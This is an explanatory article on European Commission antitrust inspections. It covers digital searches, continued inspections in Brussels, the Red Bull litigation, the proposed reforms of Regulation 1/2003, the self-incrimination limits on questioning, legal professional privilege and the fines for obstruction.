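EU law takes precedence over national law, including national constitutions. A firm therefore cannot defeat a Commission inspection decision by relying on Article 13 of the German Basic Law or Article 66 of the French constitution. If the firm lets the inspectors in, a national judge may never be involved.

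National rules on warrants still apply if a firm resists a Commission inspection, as they did in *Hoechst*, but under *Roquette Frères* the national judge can conduct only a limited review. National safeguards matter more when the Commission asks a national authority to inspect on its behalf under Article 22 of Regulation 1/2003, because the national officials then use their own powers under national law.

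A French law that the Constitutional Council reviewed in February 2026 follows the same division. Vogel & Vogel's *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide la confidentialité des consultations juridiques* (2026) explains that the law makes certain legal advice from in-house lawyers confidential in civil, commercial and administrative cases, but does not affect the EU's inspection powers. The same document may therefore be confidential when French officials search an office but not when the Commission's inspectors do.

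National constitutional courts retain some control over EU acts, but since 1986 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has declined to test those acts against the Basic Law's fundamental rights as long as the EU generally provides comparable protection. A firm challenging an inspection would have to show that EU protection had generally fallen below that level, and the lack of a warrant for one inspection would not be enough.

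## Searching servers, cloud accounts and phones

German and French law distinguish entering an office from searching it. In a digital inspection, the two can also happen at different times and in different countries. Officials may copy data at the firm's office within a few days and still be searching the copy months later, which means much of the intrusion comes after they leave.

### From the live system to the case file

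The European Commission's explanatory note on inspections, which it last revised in March 2024, covers most of the technical procedure. Other steps, such as indexing, belong to general forensic practice. Together they produce roughly this sequence:

1. The inspectors stop the data from changing. Besides having accounts blocked and computers disconnected, they may ask the firm's IT staff to switch on a "litigation hold", a function that preserves emails even if the user deletes them. The firm must inform the employees concerned. It may also have to provide log files that show how its IT staff carried out the requests.
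2. They choose the people whose data they want to search, whom lawyers call custodians. The firm has to explain its organisation and its IT systems, which helps the inspectors find out who handled the relevant prices or customers and where those people keep their files.
3. They copy the data, unless they search the live systems directly. The copy is an exact duplicate of all or part of a device, including deleted files that their software manages to recover. They can keep a laptop or phone until they leave the premises, but they may return it as soon as they have a readable duplicate.
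4. Forensic software indexes the duplicate. It lists the words in the files and records where they occur, like the index of a book. Indexing a large drive can take hours, but a search of the finished index takes seconds.
5. The inspectors enter keywords, such as the names of competitors, products or customers, and read the documents that come up.
6. They select what they consider relevant. If only one attachment to an email matters, the inspectors may still take the whole email with every attachment. The Commission can later separate the parts and give each its own reference number.
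7. They export the final selection and wipe the Commission's equipment. Any drives that the firm lent them go back unwiped.

The choice of keywords largely determines what the inspectors read. A narrow list may miss the nicknames cartel members use for each other, while a common product name may bring up many irrelevant emails. An earlier version of the Commission's note mentioned keyword tools, according to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Provides New Guidance on Dawn Raids* (2013). The current version refers only to "built-in system functionalities", but inspectors can still run keyword searches, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. The note contains no rule on how inspectors should choose their search terms or whether the firm may see them. The firm's representatives may watch the inspectors work, but following several inspectors at several screens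 is harder than reading a list of the terms.

### Cloud accounts and personal phones

Many firms now keep their email and documents with a cloud provider, on machines that may be anywhere. The Commission counts these services as part of the firm's IT environment, along with its servers and laptops. Its inspectors therefore don't have to visit the provider. They open the accounts from a computer in the firm's office, as McCann FitzGerald explains. (Firms still dispute how far this power reaches when the data is abroad.)

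Inspectors can only obtain data that they can reach from premises they have entered. McCann FitzGerald considers this a serious limitation, since many employees work partly from home and use messaging apps whose messages disappear. But speakers at a conference on inspections, which Mayer Brown helped organise and summarised on 1 June 2026, said inspectors should not automatically get access to everything that can be reached from the office. An employee's account might, for example, open a shared folder that belongs to a joint venture with no connection to the case. If the company refuses access to the folder, it has to be able to explain why, and it can be fined if the refusal is mistaken.

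The Commission treats an employee's private phone or laptop like the firm's own equipment if the employee uses it for work and the inspectors find it on the premises. The note sets no minimum amount of work use, so a single group chat with colleagues could be enough. Inspectors cannot search a phone left at home without a separate decision and a judge's approval to search the home.

The note also predates *Imagens Médicas*, in which the Court of Justice required prior review of access to such devices if that access would seriously intrude on someone's private life. The note does not provide for inspectors to seal a phone and wait for a judge.

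Its protection for private data is fairly weak. The Commission explains that individuals are not the target of its inspections, but that their names, phone numbers and email addresses may end up in its file as part of business documents. It may use them only to enforce the competition rules. A separate review is available for particularly sensitive data, which EU law defines as information about:

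- racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership
- health, sex life or sexual orientation
- genetic data, or biometric data that serves to identify a person

The firm must point out the specific files, and the inspectors "will endeavour" to review them separately. This works fairly well for a personnel department's sick notes but badly for a private phone, because the firm doesn't know what is on it, and an employee may not want to tell the employer about an illness just to keep the Commission from seeing it. Messages about a divorce or a debt usually don't fall into any of these categories. The firm can object that they have nothing to do with the subject of the inspection, but only after an inspector has read and selected them.

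### Why inspectors may copy before they read

Regulation 1/2003 lists the power to examine records before the power to copy them. This suggests that an inspector should read a document first and copy it only if it is relevant. People search a filing cabinet this way, but searching a dozen laptops this way would keep the inspectors in the office for weeks.

In 2013 the European Competition Network, made up of the Commission and the national competition authorities, recommended that all its members have the power to conduct "continued inspections", in which officials copy data and then review it at their own offices. Its *ECN recommendation on the power to collect digital evidence* reported that members did this in most cases. Some routinely copied entire drives, while others decided case by case or narrowed the data with keywords before taking it away.

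The Commission itself used the sealed envelope much less often at the time. Its documents suggested a figure of about 10% of cases, according to Jones Day. The share has probably grown since, because firms produce far more data.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted the copying of a whole server in *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway*, decided on 14 March 2013. Norwegian tax officials wanted a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared. The companies objected that the server also held irrelevant files and their employees' private correspondence. They handed over a backup, which stayed sealed while the authorities dealt with their complaint.

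The court found no violation of Article 8, by five votes to two. The companies had mixed their files on the server, so the officials could not easily copy only the relevant ones, and the officials did not have to rely on the companies to identify those files. Norwegian law also contained safeguards. The companies had received notice well in advance and could object, their representatives could be present when the officials opened the backup, and the officials had to destroy the copy after the review.

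The reasoning about mixed files also applies to a cartel case, because an authority would seldom find evidence if it had to trust the suspect to sort the files. But the tax inspection was not a surprise, and the court regarded the officials' demand as less serious than a search and seizure in a criminal investigation. *Bernh Larsen* therefore supports copying first and selecting later, as long as there are safeguards, but it does not settle how strict these must be after a surprise inspection.

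In *Nexans France and Nexans v Commission*, decided on 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice settled whether EU law allows Commission inspectors to copy hard drives and search the copies elsewhere. During the 2009 inspection at the French cable manufacturer, inspectors had copied the hard drives of several employees' computers and searched the copies in Brussels. Nexans, which was trying to overturn its cartel fine, argued that the inspectors could copy only documents they had already found relevant and had to complete the search at the company's premises.

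The Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held that copying data in order to search it is a step in examining it, so the power to examine records already covers the copy. The Commission may then add only relevant documents to its file and must delete the rest. The Court also found nothing in the Regulation that requires inspectors to carry out the whole examination on the firm's premises. It attached conditions to continuing in Brussels:

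- The Commission must have a legitimate reason, either to make the inspection effective or to avoid disrupting the firm's business too much.
- The firm must have the same rights in Brussels as it would have at its own offices.
- If the firm makes a reasoned request, the Commission must repay the extra costs that arise only because the search continues in Brussels.

Treating a copy as part of an examination stretches the ordinary meaning of the words a little, but the alternative would be worse for most firms, because their employees would have to do without their computers until the inspectors had finished reading. The requirement of a legitimate reason probably restrains the Commission very little, because the volume of data will nearly always be one.

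### Red Bull: five days on site and more than five weeks in Brussels

The inspection of the energy drink company Red Bull shows how this works. According to the EU General Court's *Red Bull e.a./Commission* (2025), the Commission suspected the company of paying retailers and wholesalers to stop selling competitors' drinks, especially in cans larger than 250 ml. It also suspected a campaign to discredit the larger cans and an agreement with other producers to limit sales of those cans.

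The surprise inspection of Red Bull's offices in Austria, France and the Netherlands began at about two in the afternoon on Monday 20 March 2023 and ended that Friday. At the final meeting in Austria, the inspectors said they would continue in Brussels, probably until the end of September, to examine the electronic data they had copied or requested. They did so from 14 to 20 June and from 29 August to 29 September, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Antitrust investigations* (2026).

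Red Bull asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision, stop the continued inspection and order the Commission to return its copies. Several of its complaints concerned the digital search:

- The inspectors had copied a large quantity of documents and emails in bulk, without sorting them first.
- The Commission had refused to provide its list of keywords, so Red Bull could not check whether the searches were relevant.
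- The inspectors had copied the data of employees who had no connection with the countries named in the decision.
- Red Bull had to make sure that its employees deleted nothing until the inspection ended, whenever that might be.
- The inspectors had taken and searched the phones of many employees without prior authorisation from the national authorities.

The complaint about the countries was weak, because the decision covered the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and named particular countries only as examples. The other complaints deserved an answer, but the EU General Court did not give one. On 15 October 2025 it held that the legality of a decision depends on the facts and law when it was adopted, here 8 March 2023. The court said that nothing the inspectors did later could make the decision unlawful, even if continuing the inspection in Brussels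 had been disproportionate. It therefore saw no need to order the Commission to produce the keywords.

The court applied the same rule to reject Red Bull's complaints about the first hour of the inspection. The company alleged that an official had hung up the phone when the head of reception tried to call security. It also said that its staff could call an outside lawyer only after 45 minutes, with the officials listening on loudspeaker. The Commission denied Red Bull's account, and the court declined to hear witnesses because the case did not depend on which account was true.

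Red Bull could not get its data back this way either, because the General Court can annul a decision but cannot order the Commission to hand over copies. The court also refused to annul "any measure" the Commission had ordered during the inspection, because Red Bull had not specified which measures it meant.

The court's approach is logical, since a decision that rests on good evidence should not become unlawful because an inspector later behaves badly. But it leaves a firm without a prompt ruling on bulk copying, which may intrude more than anything else in the inspection. Red Bull can raise the matter if the Commission eventually adopts a final decision against it, or it can claim compensation. It had applied for interim relief, but the court did not make its order on that application until 29 September 2023, the last day of the search in Brussels. The later judgment in *Imagens Médicas*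 could help the next applicant, since the Court of Justice expected the authority to define keywords in relation to the subject of the investigation, and a court can hardly verify this without seeing the keywords.

The second judgment, on 22 April 2026, concerned Red Bull's expenses. The company had sent employees and lawyers from its usual Austrian firm to Brussels, and had hired a second law firm there. It asked the Commission to reimburse travel, accommodation, daily allowances and lawyers' fees. In October 2024 the Commission refused to reimburse the fees of the two law firms.

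The General Court agreed with the Commission. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, additional costs are those the firm would not have had if the inspection had continued at its own premises. Lawyers had already assisted Red Bull there and would probably have continued to do so. The court also noted that Red Bull had claimed the fees in full and had never tried to show that part of them was additional. A firm that keeps more detailed accounts, for instance of its lawyers' travel time, might therefore be able to claim part of its fees.

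The comparison assumes that the inspection would have taken just as long at the firm's offices, which is doubtful. Officials staying in a hotel near Salzburg have a reason to finish quickly that officials at their own desks lack. If a continued inspection takes longer as a result, the firm pays for the extra hours of legal help.

### What the Commission wants to change

The Commission now wants to revise Regulation 1/2003, whose tools were designed for paper-based investigations. It set out options on 10 July 2025 in a call for evidence, *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025). Three of them concern inspections and evidence, and the Commission could adopt these in any combination.

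The mildest option is a separate power to order a firm to preserve digital and physical information. An inspection decision already carries such a duty, but the Commission could send a preservation order to a firm it had no plans to inspect. McCann FitzGerald reports that supporters told the Commission this would intrude less than a dawn raid and make the firm's duties clearer. Critics replied that case law already obliges firms to preserve evidence, and they worried about IT costs and data outside the EU. Speakers at the Mayer Brown conference warned that a firm cannot easily preserve all its data, and that a very broad order could be a disproportionate burden.

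A preservation order also removes the element of surprise, so a firm willing to destroy evidence could do so after reading the order, with no inspector in the building to notice. Such orders would be more useful for evidence held by third parties, or for data that a system deletes automatically.

Under the second option, officials could examine all business records "regardless of the storage location of the data" without first going to the firm's offices. Some national authorities had begun to try remote inspections by 2021, after the pandemic interrupted normal visits. Some respondents to the consultation saw possible savings in time and travel, while others expected the costs merely to shift. Respondents wanted at least the same safeguards as in an ordinary inspection, including a written decision, a clear scope, access to lawyers and protection for confidential legal advice. Noerr's *Reform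 of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports that companies also feared for their trade secrets.

Remote inspections had some support in the consultation, so Mayer Brown's summary of the conference exaggerates when it says that nobody wants them. But the summary gives a good reason for the resistance, which is that searching a live platform is very different from searching a data set that the company has copied. Both sides can later check what the officials searched in a copy, because it stays the same, whereas a live system changes by the minute and the company can't watch an official working in Brussels. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that some respondents therefore asked for audit trails, which record what the officials open and do. Remote access also depends on the company providing the login details, which warns it of the search. The Commission seems to prefer continued inspections,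 which combine a surprise visit with an unhurried search.

The third option would let the Commission summon people for interviews. At present it can question staff during an inspection, but it cannot order anyone to attend an interview later. According to McCann FitzGerald, supporters expected more effective investigations and fewer inspections, and pointed to the Commission's powers under the Digital Markets Act. Opponents considered interviews less effective than written questions and expected higher legal fees and more disruption. Many respondents wanted interviewees to have advance notice, a lawyer, protection against self-incrimination and a chance to correct the record. They disagreed about penalties for people who don't attend.

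The consultation closed on 2 October 2025, and the European Commission held a workshop with interested parties on 15 December, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. The Commission received 75 responses to the consultation and published a summary of them in February 2026.

The Commission originally planned to propose a new regulation in the third quarter of 2026, a date that also appears in a Council of the EU list of planned legislation. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the European Parliament would then give its opinion in late 2026 and the member states would reach agreement from 2027. By 1 June 2026 the draft had slipped to the first half of 2027, according to the Mayer Brown conference, whose speakers included a Commission official. If the later stages take as long as the Commission originally planned, the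 new powers are unlikely to apply before 2028. Firms have so far commented only on short descriptions of the options, and it was still unclear in June whether the Commission would hold a public consultation on the draft.

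## Limits on questioning staff and reading lawyers' letters

Article 20(2)(e) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission's inspectors question a firm's staff on the spot about the subject of the inspection. The Commission would also like the power to summon people for interviews. If the Commission ordered the inspection by decision, the firm must answer, but the privilege against self-incrimination lets it decline to admit an infringement. Legal professional privilege keeps the firm's confidential exchanges with certain lawyers out of the Commission's file.

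### Questions on the spot

An inspector who finds a spreadsheet might ask who wrote it, what an abbreviation stands for or where the earlier versions are. Staff have no time to prepare, and the questions may come before the firm's lawyer arrives.

A firm can't easily take back a careless answer that an employee gives during an inspection. When the firm corrects what an employee said without authority, the European Commission adds the correction to the recorded answer rather than replacing it. The Commission's note describes no such procedure for managers who do have authority, so a director's mistake may be harder to correct than a receptionist's. Firms can decline voluntary interviews, but not questioning during an inspection. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust* reports that one lawyers' association told the Commission its members advise clients against voluntary interviews because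 they are less predictable than written answers.

### Facts and admissions

The main rule on what a firm must reveal comes from *Orkem*, which the Court of Justice decided on 18 October 1989. The Commission had sent written questions to Orkem, a French chemicals company, in the same plastics investigation that led to *Hoechst*. The Court of Justice (1989) applied the same reasoning that day to another company, Solvay, and the official summary of that judgment sets out the rule. A firm must supply the facts it knows and the documents it has, even if they help to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not compel answers that might involve admitting an infringement, because the Commission has to prove the infringement.

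The Court found that neither the member states' laws nor human rights treaties gave companies a general right to refuse to give evidence against themselves. It based the narrower protection on the rights of the defence, because a firm could hardly defend itself later if the Commission had already forced it to confess.

The Court of First Instance applied the rule in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001). After several inspections, the Commission asked Mannesmann, a German maker of steel tubes, about meetings with its European and Japanese competitors. Mannesmann refused to answer four of the questions. The table paraphrases the requests the court upheld and those it annulled.

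| Mannesmann had to answer | Mannesmann could refuse |
|---|---|
| When and where did the meetings take place, and which firms attended? | What was the purpose of the meetings? |
| Who represented your firm, and what travel records do you have for them? | What did the participants decide? |
| What invitations, agendas, minutes and internal notes do you have? | How did those decisions influence the way you carried out your earlier agreements on prices and quotas? |

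Mannesmann had to describe the purpose of a meeting only if it couldn't find the documents, but the court still annulled the request because the company might have had to answer it. In *Orkem*, one forbidden question asked for details of "every step or concerted measure which may have been envisaged or adopted" to support price increases, according to the case digest *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*. Any full answer would have confirmed that the company had coordinated its prices.

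Facts and admissions are harder to separate than the table suggests. A firm that lists its secret meetings with competitors, names the managers who went and hands over the minutes has admitted nearly everything. Mannesmann argued that the European Court of Human Rights had gone further in *Funke* and barred authorities from forcing a suspect to produce evidence against itself. The Court of First Instance replied that it could not apply the European Convention on Human Rights directly, and that EU law gave equivalent protection. EU protection was in fact weaker if Mannesmann read *Funke* correctly.

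The Commission's practical argument was better. It could hardly enforce the cartel rules if firms had no duty to cooperate, and a firm that provides facts and documents can still dispute the Commission's interpretation of them later.

Both *Orkem* and *Mannesmann* were about written requests, but the Court of First Instance held that the protection applies from the first stage of an investigation, so it should cover spoken questions too. A sales manager would then have to answer "Who attended the meeting in your diary on 4 May?" but could refuse to answer "Did you agree on prices there?" The manager would have only a few seconds to make a distinction that Mannesmann had 30 days and a team of lawyers to make.

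A refusal to answer may not hinder the Commission much, because it can look for the answer in the firm's documents, which the *Orkem* rule does not protect. It can also follow the inspection with a written request. In *Solvay*, the Court of Justice allowed it to demand documents that its inspectors had been unable to copy.

### The fuller right of individuals

People have a wider right to silence than companies do. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Italian securities regulator Consob fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing (trading on confidential information) and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate. DB had repeatedly asked to postpone his hearing, and when he appeared, he declined to answer questions.

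On 2 February 2021 the Court held that an authority may not penalise an individual for refusing to give answers that might establish his liability for an offence carrying criminal penalties or administrative penalties of a criminal nature. The same applies if prosecutors could use the evidence in later criminal proceedings against him, as eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings* explains. However, he can't rely on the right to justify refusing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics.

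The difference from *Orkem* is greatest for factual questions. The law firm Elvinger Hoss points out in *Right to silence for individuals charged with market abuse offences* that an individual may also withhold plain facts if they could later support the case against him. A company must say whether its manager attended a meeting, but a manager who faces charges himself need not. The Court expressly refused to apply its case law on companies to individuals.

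This makes sense if the right exists to protect people from pressure to convict themselves, since a company can't feel that pressure. But a company can answer questions only through people, and they do feel it.

In a Commission inspection, an employee normally speaks for the firm, and the Commission can fine only the firm. An employee therefore probably cannot rely on *DB v Consob* just because an answer would harm the employer. But some member states also punish individuals for cartels or rigged bids. If an answer could expose the employee to such punishment, the Court's reasoning would support a right to stay silent, even about facts. However, the judgment applies to people who are "charged", and it does not settle whether that includes an employee whom nobody has accused yet.

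An employee at personal risk needs a separate lawyer, because the firm's lawyers act for the firm, which may want to cooperate in return for leniency. Portolano Cavallo's *The European Court of Justice recognizes the right to silence of individuals* raises the possibility that a company under investigation for market abuse could instead benefit from its staff's silence. If only one director of a small firm knows the facts, that director's silence could give the company much of the protection it lacks under *Orkem*.

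### Which lawyers' letters are protected

Regulation 17 contained no protection for lawyers' letters. In 1979 the Commission ordered AM & S Europe, a company based in Britain, to produce papers that the company considered privileged. The French government argued that the papers had no protection because no Community rule provided for it. The Court of Justice's *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982) rejected this after comparing the member states' laws. The Court found that they all protected written communications between lawyer and client on two conditions, and it adopted both:

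- **The communication serves the client's rights of defence.** This covers everything the client and the lawyer write to each other after the Commission opens its procedure, and earlier letters if they relate to the same subject.
- **The lawyer is independent**, which means that the client does not employ the lawyer.

The client remains free to disclose the letters. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the protection can also cover papers that a business prepares to seek outside legal advice, and internal summaries of that advice.

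The lawyer must also be entitled to practise in a member state, although the client may live in a different one. The Agreement on the European Economic Area extended the privilege to lawyers from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway (OECD, 2018). Advice from a lawyer qualified only in the United States is not protected. Nor, since Brexit, is advice from a lawyer qualified only in the United Kingdom, where AM & S found its lawyers. The Court of Justice justified the privilege partly on the ground that lawyers are subject to ethical rules and discipline. This is a good reason to exclude unregulated consultants, but a weak one for excluding New York attorneys, who can also lose their licence for misconduct.

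The independence requirement has caused more dispute. In February 2003 the Commission inspected Akzo Nobel Chemicals and its subsidiary Akcros near Manchester. Inspectors copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and Mr S., a member of the Dutch bar who worked in Akzo's legal department. His contract required Akzo to respect his professional independence.

The Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission & Ors* (2010) held that no such guarantee is enough. An employed lawyer depends economically on his employer and cannot ignore its commercial strategy, so he is less able to deal with conflicts between his professional duties and the company's aims. Mr S. was also Akzo's coordinator for competition law, which the Court thought tied him even more closely to the business.

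According to the Commission, one of the two emails asked for comments on a draft letter, the other changed some wording, and it had used neither when it fined the companies in November 2009. It argued that the companies therefore had nothing left to gain from the case. The Court disagreed, because a breach of privilege occurs when an official seizes the document, not when the Commission relies on it.

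### The sealed envelope

If seizure is already a breach, officials need some way to secure a disputed letter without reading it. In *AM & S* the company suggested that an independent third party should check the papers. The British government and the European lawyers' associations also wanted an outside expert. The Court of Justice left the decision to the Commission, subject to the Court's own review. The procedure now works as follows:

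1. **The firm makes its claim.** It identifies the document and explains why the privilege applies, for example by naming the lawyer and the purpose of the letter, without revealing the advice.
2. **The inspectors may ask for a brief look.** At Akcros, the team leader glanced through the papers with a company representative at her side, after a long discussion and a warning about obstruction. The General Court held in 2007 that a firm may refuse even this if a glance would reveal the contents, provided that it gives reasons.
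3. **The inspectors seal what remains in dispute.** They put a copy in an envelope and take it to Brussels. At Akcros they did this with two of the five disputed documents. They put the other three, including the emails with Mr S., straight into the file.
4. **The firm and the Commission exchange arguments.** Akzo wrote on 17 February 2003, and the Commission replied on 1 April that it was not convinced, giving Akzo two weeks to comment. A firm can now also turn to the hearing officer, a Commission official who protects the parties' procedural rights. *Chapter 2 Investigation* of the 2011 rules on hearing officers allows this official to examine a document that the firm has withheld, if the firm agrees to show it.
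5. **The Commission adopts a formal decision.** On 8 May 2003 it rejected Akzo's claim and gave notice that it would open the envelope, according to the text of the 2007 judgment on the legal database Trans-Lex.
6. **The firm can go to court.** It can challenge the decision and ask a judge to suspend it. The Commission should not read the papers until the firm has had this opportunity, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Can in-house lawyers still advise on competition law issues* explains.
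7. **The court rules on the claim.** The judges can read the documents themselves. The papers in *AM & S* lay in a sealed envelope at the Court's registry, and the Commission sent the President of the lower court copies of Akzo's unsealed papers in confidence. If the privilege applies, the Commission may not use the document. If not, it can open the envelope and add the contents to its file.

(This procedure is separate from the sealed envelopes of a continued inspection, which hold unsearched data.)

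The procedure is slow. Akzo's case ended more than seven years after the inspection, though by then the Commission had completed its investigation without the emails. A firm could exploit the delay by claiming privilege for papers that plainly don't qualify, but according to the OECD paper, the Commission may fine firms that make clearly unfounded claims merely to gain time.

The bigger problem is that the procedure suits a folder of letters better than an email account. The law firm CMS advises that officials may copy an entire storage device containing privileged files without examining it first. They then sort the files in Brussels and delete what they may not keep. An inspector may have opened a privileged letter before the company can object.

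### Vinci and the emails in bulk

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Vinci Construction and GTM Génie Civil et Services v. France*, decided on 2 April 2015. In October 2007, French competition officials had searched the offices of two construction companies with a judge's authorisation. They seized many computer files and some employees' entire mailboxes. The companies asked the judge to annul the seizures. He accepted that the mailboxes included correspondence with lawyers, but checked only whether the officials had followed the formal rules.

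The European Court of Human Rights did not regard the seizures as "massive and indiscriminate", because the officials had tried to limit their search and had drawn up a detailed inventory. It found a violation of Article 8 because the review that followed was weak. The companies could not look at the contents of the files during the search or discuss whether the officials should take them, so they were entitled to a concrete review afterwards. If a firm identifies particular documents and gives reasons why they are privileged or irrelevant, the judge must examine them, decide whether taking them was proportionate and order their return where appropriate.

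This gives the judge a substantial role, but it protects the firm less than the sealed-envelope procedure does. *Vinci* allows officials to take the letters first, so they may learn about the firm's defence before a judge orders them to return the letters. The firm must also find its lawyers' letters among thousands of emails before it can object to their seizure.

### Newer rulings on legal advice

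The Court of Justice has since described the protection of legal advice more broadly in two tax cases. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, in December 2022, it held that Article 7 of the Charter protects both the content and the existence of legal consultations, so EU law could not make lawyers reveal to others that a client had consulted them about a tax arrangement. In September 2024 it held that Article 7 protects legal advice in any field of law, and that an order to a Luxembourg law firm to hand over its files on a client's corporate investments violated that right.

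The rulings did not require the client to be preparing a defence, so they are hard to reconcile with the first condition in *AM & S*, which protects a letter only if it serves the client's rights of defence. A firm could now argue that a lawyer's advice on a distribution contract deserves protection even if nobody expected an investigation when the lawyer wrote it.

The Commission shows little sign of having changed its practice. Its explanatory note on inspections mentions privilege without defining it, and was last revised in March 2024, before the Luxembourg ruling. The practical difference may also be small, since *AM & S* already covers earlier letters on the subject of the investigation, and inspectors should not be taking letters on other subjects. The newer rulings concerned outside lawyers, so they don't directly help in-house lawyers, whom *Akzo Nobel* excluded.

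### The dispute over in-house lawyers

Companies have continued to press for privilege to cover in-house lawyers, and eight respondents to the consultation on Regulation 1/2003 asked for this, according to Hogan Lovells. Their best argument is that the current rule could weaken compliance. Firms must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, and the lawyer who knows the business best may hesitate to put a frank warning in writing if the Commission can later use it as evidence that management knew the risk. Akzo also complained that the same email might be confidential in a national investigation but not in the Commission's. The Court of Justice answered that national and EU authorities have separate powers and may follow different rules.

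In a November 2025 paper, summarised in Hausfeld's *Competition Policy Brief*, Commission staff argued against any change. They found that only five member states (Belgium, Ireland, Hungary, the Netherlands and Portugal) recognise some form of in-house privilege in national competition investigations. France may become the sixth, under a law that its Constitutional Council reviewed in February 2026. The staff also expected a change to make investigations longer, because in-house lawyers often give commercial advice too, and officials would have to separate it from legal advice message by message. A broad privilege could also let a firm hide evidence by sending it through the legal department.

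Hausfeld, a law firm known for suing cartel members on behalf of their customers, agrees with the Commission's staff and gives examples of abuse. An American court found that Google had trained employees to add in-house lawyers to their written communications. Another found that Amazon had improperly labelled business documents as privileged. These cases show that abuse is a real risk, though the courts did detect it.

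Hausfeld's two European examples suggest that a broad privilege rule might have kept important evidence from the authorities, though neither case involved abuse of privilege. The Commission used documents from in-house lawyers who had helped the drug company Teva design a strategy against competitors, and the Spanish authority relied on handwritten notes by the legal director of Merck Sharp & Dohme. The authorities could read these papers because the privilege did not cover them.

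A narrower rule could protect a written legal opinion but not every email copied to a lawyer. This would address much of the concern about abuse, but not the Court's objection in *Akzo Nobel* that the lawyer depends on the employer, which applies equally to a carefully written opinion.

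## What happens when a firm resists

EU law gives a firm the right to ask inspectors to seal a lawyer's letter in an envelope. But a firm that locks its doors, breaks a seal or deletes messages breaches its duty to submit to the inspection. The Commission can impose fines on its own, but it has no police force, so it depends on the member states for physical force.

### When the inspectors need the police

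Article 20(6) of Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009) requires member states to provide this help, through the police where appropriate. If national law requires a judge's approval, Article 20(7) lets the authorities apply for it before the inspection, as a precaution. This can save a lot of time. In 1987 Hoechst kept the inspectors out for about ten weeks while the German cartel office tried to get a warrant.

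In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Communities settled how much the judge may examine. Roquette Frères, a French company, sold an industrial cleaning agent and an ingredient used by cheese and tofu makers. The Commission believed that the company's managers regularly met competitors to share out the market and agree minimum prices. On 10 September 1998 it ordered an inspection and asked the French government for help in case the company resisted.

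Four days later, French officials applied to a judge in Lille. They attached the inspection decision and the text of the *Hoechst* judgment, but no evidence. The judge approved the application the same day. When the inspectors arrived on 16 September, Roquette cooperated, though it expressed reservations about the copying of some documents. Nobody needed to use force, but the company still appealed against the judge's order.

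French law required a judge to verify that a search was justified, and the judge in Lille had received nothing to verify it with. Under *Hoechst*, however, national judges could not overrule the Commission on whether an inspection was necessary. On appeal, the French Court of Cassation therefore asked the Court of Justice whether a judge could refuse a search in such a case.

The Court of Justice held that the national judge must check independently that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor disproportionate. Force is arbitrary if there are no reasonable grounds to suspect the firm. The EU courts apply almost the same test to the Commission's decision to inspect, but the Court still wanted a separate check because breaking into an office invades privacy more than asking to see documents does. The Commission must therefore explain to the judge, in some detail, what information and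 evidence it has.

To decide whether force is proportionate, the judge considers how serious the suspected infringement is, how the firm was involved and how important the missing evidence is. The judge may refuse if the suspected harm to competition is so small, the firm's likely role so limited or the evidence so marginal that a forced search would be manifestly excessive.

Article 20(8) of Regulation 1/2003, adopted later that year, sets similar limits. Together, the judgment and the article produce these rules:

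| The national judge may | The national judge may not |
|---|---|
| Check that the inspection decision is authentic | Decide whether the inspection decision is lawful, which only the EU courts can do |
| Ask for detailed explanations of the suspicion, its seriousness and the firm's involvement | Demand the evidence in the Commission's file |
| Refuse force that would be arbitrary or excessive | Refuse because the inspection seems unnecessary |
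| Ask for more information if the explanations are insufficient | Reject the request without first giving the Commission a chance to add to it |

The Court kept the Commission's file closed to national judges because national procedures might reveal the Commission's informants, and because sending thick files to several countries could delay inspections that have to start everywhere at the same time. It also warned national judges that referring a question to Luxembourg before an inspection could make the plan public and leave inspectors nothing to find.

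The Court then indicated that the Commission had given enough information about Roquette. The inspection decision did not say whether the suspicion came from a complaint, a witness or documents, but it described the secret meetings in such detail that a judge could conclude that the Commission had evidence. This inference is generous, because an official who relies on one mistaken informant can write an equally detailed account. The EU courts can examine the evidence itself, as they did for Symrise, but the police may already have forced their way in by then.

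The condition for precautionary orders is also easy to meet in a cartel case. The Commission must explain why it would be impossible, or very difficult, to establish the facts without one. In the Roquette case, it said the suspected agreements were secret by nature, and the Court thought this was probably enough. Almost every cartel is secret, so a judge will rarely have reason to refuse an order on this ground.

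Police can get inspectors into a building, but they can do little once someone inside has deleted a message. In the main cases since 2006, the inspectors were already inside when the obstruction began.

### What resistance can cost

Under Article 23(1), the Commission can fine a firm for refusing an inspection that it ordered by decision, producing incomplete records, giving misleading answers or breaking a seal. Negligence is enough for a fine. Article 24 also lets the Commission impose daily penalties to make a firm submit to an inspection. The table shows the maximum fines and daily penalties for a firm with a turnover of €50 billion.

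| Penalty | Ceiling | Maximum for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for obstruction, Article 23(1) | 1% of total turnover in the previous business year | €500 million |
| Penalty for each day of refusal, Article 24 | 5% of average daily turnover in the previous business year | About €6.8 million a day |
| Fine for the infringement itself, Article 23(2) | 10% of total turnover in the previous business year | €5 billion |

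The firm's average daily turnover is €50 billion divided by 365, or about €137 million, and 5% of that is about €6.8 million. At this rate, the daily penalties would reach the maximum fine for obstruction after 73 days and the maximum for the infringement after two years. These periods are the same for a firm of any size. Article 24 doesn't limit the number of days, but the Commission may set a lower total once the firm complies.

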